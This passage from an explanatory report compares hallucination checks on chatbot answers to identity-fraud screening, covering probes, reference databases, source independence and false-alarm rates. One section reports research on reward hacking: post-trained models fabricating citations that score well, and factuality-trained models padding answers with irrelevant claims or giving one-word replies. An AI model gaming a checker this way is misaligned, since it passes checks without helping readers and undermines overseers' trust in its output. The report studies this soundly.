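A probe needs the model's hidden states, which companies usually don't provide for their leading models. Outside users can still ask a question repeatedly and calculate the entropy from the text of the answers alone, as Farquhar and colleagues did with GPT-4.

Another option is to pass the finished answer through an open model and read that model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues did this when they tested probes on other models' answers. Gupta and Buscaldi found that the open model may work even if it is smaller than the one that wrote the answer. Using the best classifier for each model, they located the start of false passages written by Mistral (7 billion parameters) with an average precision of 24% from the hidden states of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 22% from Mistral's own. The comparison used only 57 starting points and one training run, and two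 of the five classifiers did better with Mistral's own hidden states.

The method needs a trained probe as well as a second model. When Manakul and colleagues used only the average probability an open model assigned to GPT-3's words, they identified the false sentences in partly true passages little better than by guessing. The open model may have given a true sentence a low probability just because it would have phrased it differently.

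The answers in these probe studies came from models with at most about 70 billion parameters. Probes on an open model may be less accurate on text from the leading closed models of late 2026, since probes already did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones.

### Deciding what to look up first

These signals are more useful for deciding what to check first than for deciding what is true. Suppose an answer contains 60 names, dates and other entities, and 6 are false. At its reported rates, the best probe on Llama 3.3 would flag about 4 of the false entities and 5 of the true ones. Looking up those 9 or 10 would turn up about 4 errors, compared with about 1 from looking up 10 at random. The other 2 false entities would be among the about 50 that the probe did not flag.

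False alarms do much more harm when the same signal is used to stop a model from answering than when it is used to list details to check, where each one leads to only one unnecessary search. Obeso and colleagues tested stopping the model on short factual questions by ending the response whenever a token's score was too high. To reduce hallucinations meaningfully, they had to give up about half of the correct answers.

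Some evidence suggests that the ranking works. When Farquhar and colleagues set aside the claims with the highest entropy, a larger share of the remaining claims was true. When they removed more than 20% of the claims, they got slightly better results by instead showing GPT-4 the sampled answers and asking whether the original was correct.

Evidence that ranking saves checking effort is more indirect. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 grading Gemma's corrections with probes during the first 300 steps of training, and estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000. This saving is on automatic grading and doesn't measure how much time a person would save when checking an answer. They also propose using a more expensive checker only when a probe is unsure, but they did not test this.

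None of these experiments timed readers with and without a ranked list. A list could save them many searches, or it could lead them to trust everything it doesn't flag. A reader should therefore look up any detail that would do serious harm if wrong, such as a child's dose, even when the model gives the same number every time.

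## How far do identity-fraud methods carry over to checking model output?

A reader who looks up the details in a chatbot's answer has much the same problem as the lender with Sam's application. Each detail may be real, but the reader still has to find out whether they belong together. Several of the lender's methods work here too, but others depend on things an answer doesn't have, such as an official register or a history.

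### One record, starting with the hardest detail

A lender can catch a false identity by comparing the applicant's details with a single record, and references need the same check. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a test set of genuine and false references to research papers, with most of the false ones made by altering real entries. A program that tested only whether each reference's identifier worked caught 21.8% of the false ones. It could not catch a reference with a working identifier and the wrong authors.

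The best detail to check first is the hardest to guess, because agreement on it carries the highest match weight. This is the Social Security number for Sam, usually the title or identifier for a reference, and for a biography it might be the title of a dissertation. Such a detail normally leads to a single record, while "British botanist" could lead to hundreds.

But a detail that is hard to guess can still be attached to the wrong person or paper. The fraudster stole a real child's number, and models attach real preprint numbers to papers that don't exist. After using the detail to find a record, the checker still has to make sure that everything else matches the record exactly. Almost all the language models in the HALLMARK study did worst on titles that were wrong by a word or two and on author lists taken from another paper, both of which look plausible unless they are compared with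 the record.

### What a missing record means

Lenders learned not to treat a short credit file as proof of fraud, since many real people have one. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of the equivalent mistake in reference checking. They searched for each reference's title in three databases and compared several rules for flagging references.

| Rule | False references caught | Genuine references flagged |
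|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if fewer than half have it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |
| Flag if all sources lack it or a record conflicts with the reference | 82.0% | 5.1% |

The first rule flags most real papers because they are often missing from one database. Flagging a reference only when all three databases lack its title removes nearly all the false alarms, but it misses every false reference with a real title. The last rule catches those by looking for conflicts. It comes from Kim and colleagues' own program, which they developed alongside the test set, so they treat its score as an upper bound.

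A search may also fail for reasons unrelated to the reference. One of the databases began requiring an access key in early 2026, and a checker without one could mistake the refused request for an empty result.

Checks on model output can wrongly flag recent papers, much as identity-fraud checks can wrongly flag recent immigrants. Without access to databases, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of genuine references in the main set, which come mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025. Many of the later papers appeared after its training data ended. Claude Opus 4.7, which has more recent training data, wrongly flagged about 7% in both periods when the researchers first tested it.

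A matching record doesn't confirm details it leaves out. Tong and colleagues point out that a false reference can match a database record because the record omits the field that is wrong in the reference. Similarly, a "yes" from the Social Security Administration doesn't confirm an applicant's address.

### Are the confirming sources independent?

Sam's credit file matches his application only because it repeats what the fraudster wrote on an earlier one. News reports can give the same false reassurance. If a newspaper is four times as likely to print a true claim as a false one, one report gives 2 bits of evidence. Three newspapers that checked the claim separately give 6 bits, which multiplies the odds by 64, but three reprints of one agency story still give only 2.

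In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The share in the full collection is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and left out the near-copies of many sampled articles.

They then tested whether language models count copies as separate confirmations. The models read news reports containing lies about invented people, so they had no other knowledge to check the reports against. The table shows how many of 80 lies each model accepted as true.

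| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Copies had a large effect on the two small models, and the note that the reports had one source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every lie with the note, but without it accepted all 80 lies when the three reports used different wording. Different wording is easy to produce from a single source, so it is weak evidence of independence. These models are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, which may do better.

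Removing the copies before the model sees them is more reliable. When Metales and colleagues showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies, the share of copied lies it accepted fell from 57–67% to 9%. For rewritten copies that also contained invented details, the share was still 34%.

Someone checking by hand can trace each source back to where its information came from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls this origin the evidence root and requires at least two different roots. A press release and four articles based on it share one root, while an original report and a separate analysis that does its own checking have two.

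Errors can also reveal copying. Independent sources often agree on a correct date because it is correct, but they seldom make the same mistake. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes older methods that find copied sources by their shared false values and give those sources less weight. It also shows that these methods can fail when most of the sources copied the same error, because a program that decides what is true by majority will accept the error and treat the correct sources as mistaken.

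None of this detects sources that coordinate without copying each other. For example, each sham company in the 2013 fraud ring could have looked like a separate source. Metales and colleagues do not solve the corresponding problem in news.

### Patterns across many outputs

Lenders look for applicants who share a phone or Social Security number. Publishers could similarly keep a list of confirmed false references and search new papers for them, which would catch an invented work as it spreads from one bibliography to the next. A shared false reference is less suspicious than a shared Social Security number, though, because the two researchers may simply have used the same chatbot.

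Patterns can also reveal a problem that no single case proves. Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of invented references from the rise in failed searches, without identifying each one. Such an estimate is useful for setting policy, but it gives an editor no reason to reject a particular paper.

### What an answer lacks

The comparison with fraud works best for references, because published papers have records, while most statements in an answer don't. Nobody keeps a register of who taught whom or why a company failed, and a little-known person may have no reliable biography. Even for papers, the databases are less complete than the government's list of Social Security numbers.

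As tools improve, more of their errors are also the kind that records are least useful for catching. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, reports that some newer research tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. The remaining problems are small bibliographic errors and real papers cited for claims they don't support.

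Causal and interpretive claims have no fields to compare. A record can confirm that a bank raised its interest rate in March and that house prices fell in June, but it has no field for whether one caused the other. The checker has to look for a source that makes the causal claim and judge its argument. If two good sources disagree, a "conflict" result reflects their disagreement and doesn't show that the model invented anything.

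Lenders can also compare Sam's six-month-old file with his stated age of 30, and they can watch his account after it opens. A chatbot's answer has no history or later activity to check, and a user who acts on a wrong detail may never find out. The model's record on similar questions is the closest substitute, and it gives the checker a base rate. The checker can also ask the model the same question 20 times and see what changes. Repeated questions would be less useful against a fraudster, who would have memorised Sam's birth date.

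### Does training give models a fraudster's incentive?

A fraudster chooses details that will pass the lender's checks, and changes them when the checks change. The experts whom the Federal Reserve consulted expected new checks on Social Security numbers to push some fraudsters towards organisations that can't use those checks. A model that fills a gap with a likely date usually isn't trying to pass a check. But if developers reward a model for passing one, training could favour whatever passes, including fabrications, without any intent to deceive.

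*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. Naboulsi gave 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some raw and others with post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The citation fabrication rate was 4.8% in the raw models and 56.7% in the post-trained ones.

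Asking for citations greatly increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the same models before post-training. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Naboulsi also trained a scoring program on visible features of citations, with no information about which cited works existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

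Training that rewarded answers for looking well sourced would produce this pattern. So would post-training that simply taught the models to follow instructions, including requests for sources they don't have. Naboulsi predicted that the increase would be largest where fabrication was most tempting, but it wasn't. The paper's answer is "possibly, but not proven", and it does not claim that the models intend to deceive. Settling the matter would require changing the reward during training and comparing the results.

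Other researchers have used fact-checking scores to train models. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five such methods and applied them to the same Llama model. None of the resulting models was clearly better overall than the original. One method counted any supported claim as a success, even one irrelevant to the question, and 36% of the biographies its model wrote contained such claims. Another method trained its model on short factual questions, and that model answered requests for long texts with a single word.

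*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports the same kind of padding. Without a reward for relevance, the trained model added true but irrelevant general statements, so its answers won as few as 36.9% of comparisons with the original model's. With that reward, its answers won 54.4%, and the share of supported claims still rose by 23.1 percentage points.

Training a model against a checker can therefore produce text that passes the check without helping the reader, much as Sam's punctual repayments build a good credit score. However, the padding in these two studies was true, so they don't show a model learning which false details a checker will miss. That remains a plausible risk, and a developer who trains a model against one detector should test it with another.

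### When most flags are wrong

CiteAnchor catches 80.9% of false references and wrongly flags 1.87% of genuine ones. If it checked 10,000 references and 1% were false, it would catch 81 of the 100 false references and wrongly flag 185 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 81 of its 266 flags (30%) would be correct.

With recall *r*, a false-alarm rate *f* and a base rate *b*, the calculation is:

precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

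| Share fabricated | Fabricated references flagged | Genuine references flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 187 | 4% |
| 1% | 81 | 185 | 30% |
| 5% | 405 | 178 | 69% |
| 14%, as in the test set | 1,133 | 161 | 88% |

When fabrications become rarer, the checker still raises about as many false alarms. If research tools with built-in verification bring the share of fabrications down to one in 1,000, false alarms will make up 24 out of every 25 flags the same checker raises.

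Higher recall doesn't solve this. Kim and colleagues combined their program with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and caught 99.0% of false references, while wrongly flagging 3.7% of genuine ones. If 1% of references were false, only 21% of its flags would be right, a smaller share than CiteAnchor's, because precision at a given base rate depends on the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. The test sets differ, so this doesn't show which system is better.

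A flag from CiteAnchor multiplies the odds of fabrication by 80.9 ÷ 1.87, or about 43. If the odds start at 1 to 99, they become 43 to 99, which is the 30% in the table. A flag from a second check that was equally accurate and fully independent would multiply the odds by 43 again and raise the probability to 95%. Two programs that search the same databases are not independent, since both will wrongly flag a real paper that is missing from those databases.

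How certain a checker needs to be depends on how its flags will be used. An author who receives 266 flags on a large bibliography can look them all up, and if about 30% turn out to be fabricated references, the checker is accurate enough for that purpose. But if a conference considers punishing an innocent author 99 times as bad as missing a guilty one, it should act only when the probability of guilt is above 99%, and a single automated flag does not provide nearly that much certainty.

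arXiv can now suspend authors for a year if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked model output (CERN Courier, 2026). The reason, according to an announcement quoted by 404 Media, is that after such a discovery "we can't trust anything in the paper". A chatbot's comment left in the text easily counts as incontrovertible evidence, but a failed search for a cited paper or a wrong author on a real one does not.

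Conferences have had people check flagged references before penalising a paper. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports that the conference's automated checker had a significant false-positive rate. For example, it would flag a cited paper in another language if its title had been translated into English. At least three people examined each paper with flagged references, the organisers rejected only papers with confirmed fabrications, and authors could appeal. In 2026, ACL, which runs a leading conference on language technology, found more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent work, and had experts confirm each flagged reference.

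Reviewers should check the output against evidence that the model didn't use. If a reference gives a volume and page numbers, the journal's contents page will show whether a different article is on those pages.

Conferences also have to decide whether a reference to a real work with wrong details counts as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of checkers changed depending on this choice. Conferences haven't agreed on it, so an author could face rejection at one and a request for corrections at another for the same reference.

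Human time is the main expense in screening. Tong and colleagues estimate that CiteAnchor costs about $12 for 3,356 references, so 10,000 would cost about $36. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 266 flags, the review would take 22 hours. Checking all 10,000 references by hand at the same rate would take more than 800 hours.

### Checking one paragraph from start to finish

Suppose a model writes this about Nora Whitcombe, a fictional botanist:

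> Nora Whitcombe (1931–1998) was a British botanist. She studied at the University of Leeds and spent thirty years at a marine research station in Essex. The floods of 1953 led her to study salt-marsh plants. In "Salt tolerance in sea aster seedlings" (*Journal of Coastal Botany*, volume 12, 1964), she showed that the seedlings survive for six weeks in seawater.

The checker first groups the claims. The text presents one woman's life, so all the claims about her have to fit one person. The checker has to compare the claims about the paper with the paper itself.

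A search for the name finds two people, the botanist and a rose breeder from Kent. The paper's title is the hardest detail to guess, so the checker looks it up next. The journal's contents page lists it, and the paper gives its author's address as the research station in Essex. The station's newsletter has an obituary of Nora Whitcombe that mentions the paper. The checker now has a record of one woman and compares the other details with it.

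| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British botanist, born in 1931, studied at Leeds | The obituary gives all three | Match |
| Died in 1998 | The obituary gives 2004 | Conflict |
| Thirty years at the station | The obituary names the station but gives no dates | Missing |
| The floods led her to salt-marsh plants | The obituary says she began this work in 1954 and gives no reason | Missing |
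| Title, author, journal, volume and year of the paper | The contents page agrees | Match |
| Seedlings survive for six weeks in seawater | The paper reports six weeks in diluted seawater, but only ten days at full strength | Conflict |

The rose breeder died in 1998. A program that checked each claim separately could have found that date on the breeder's page and accepted it for the botanist, which is the error D-FActScore was designed to catch. Two family-history websites also give 1998 for the botanist, but they use the same sentence and cite no source. They count as one source at most, and the obituary from the station where she worked is better evidence.

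The claim that the floods led her to change subject is plausible because the dates fit. But the dates would fit equally well if she had changed subject for a new job, so the checker marks the cause as missing. An interview in which she explained her choice would be good evidence of the cause.

The checker can now correct the year of death and the finding about seawater, and keep the details that match, though the evidence doesn't show why the model wrote 1998. The checker should remove the claims about the thirty years and the floods, or keep them with a note that nobody has confirmed them. Without the obituary, the checker would have needed to abstain on the year of death, because the only dated record might have belonged to someone else.

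There seems to be no published test of the whole procedure, but we can estimate how long it would take. The students who checked claims for Fan and colleagues spent roughly five minutes on each claim, so checking the eight claims about Whitcombe at that pace would take about 40 minutes.

Searches for Fan and colleagues' automatic judge cost about 11 cents for about 120 claims, not counting the cost of running the model, but its verdict would probably differ from a human checker's on one of the eight. A reader with only a few minutes could let a program find the sources, then open the paper to check the sentence about seawater, the one someone might use to plan an experiment.
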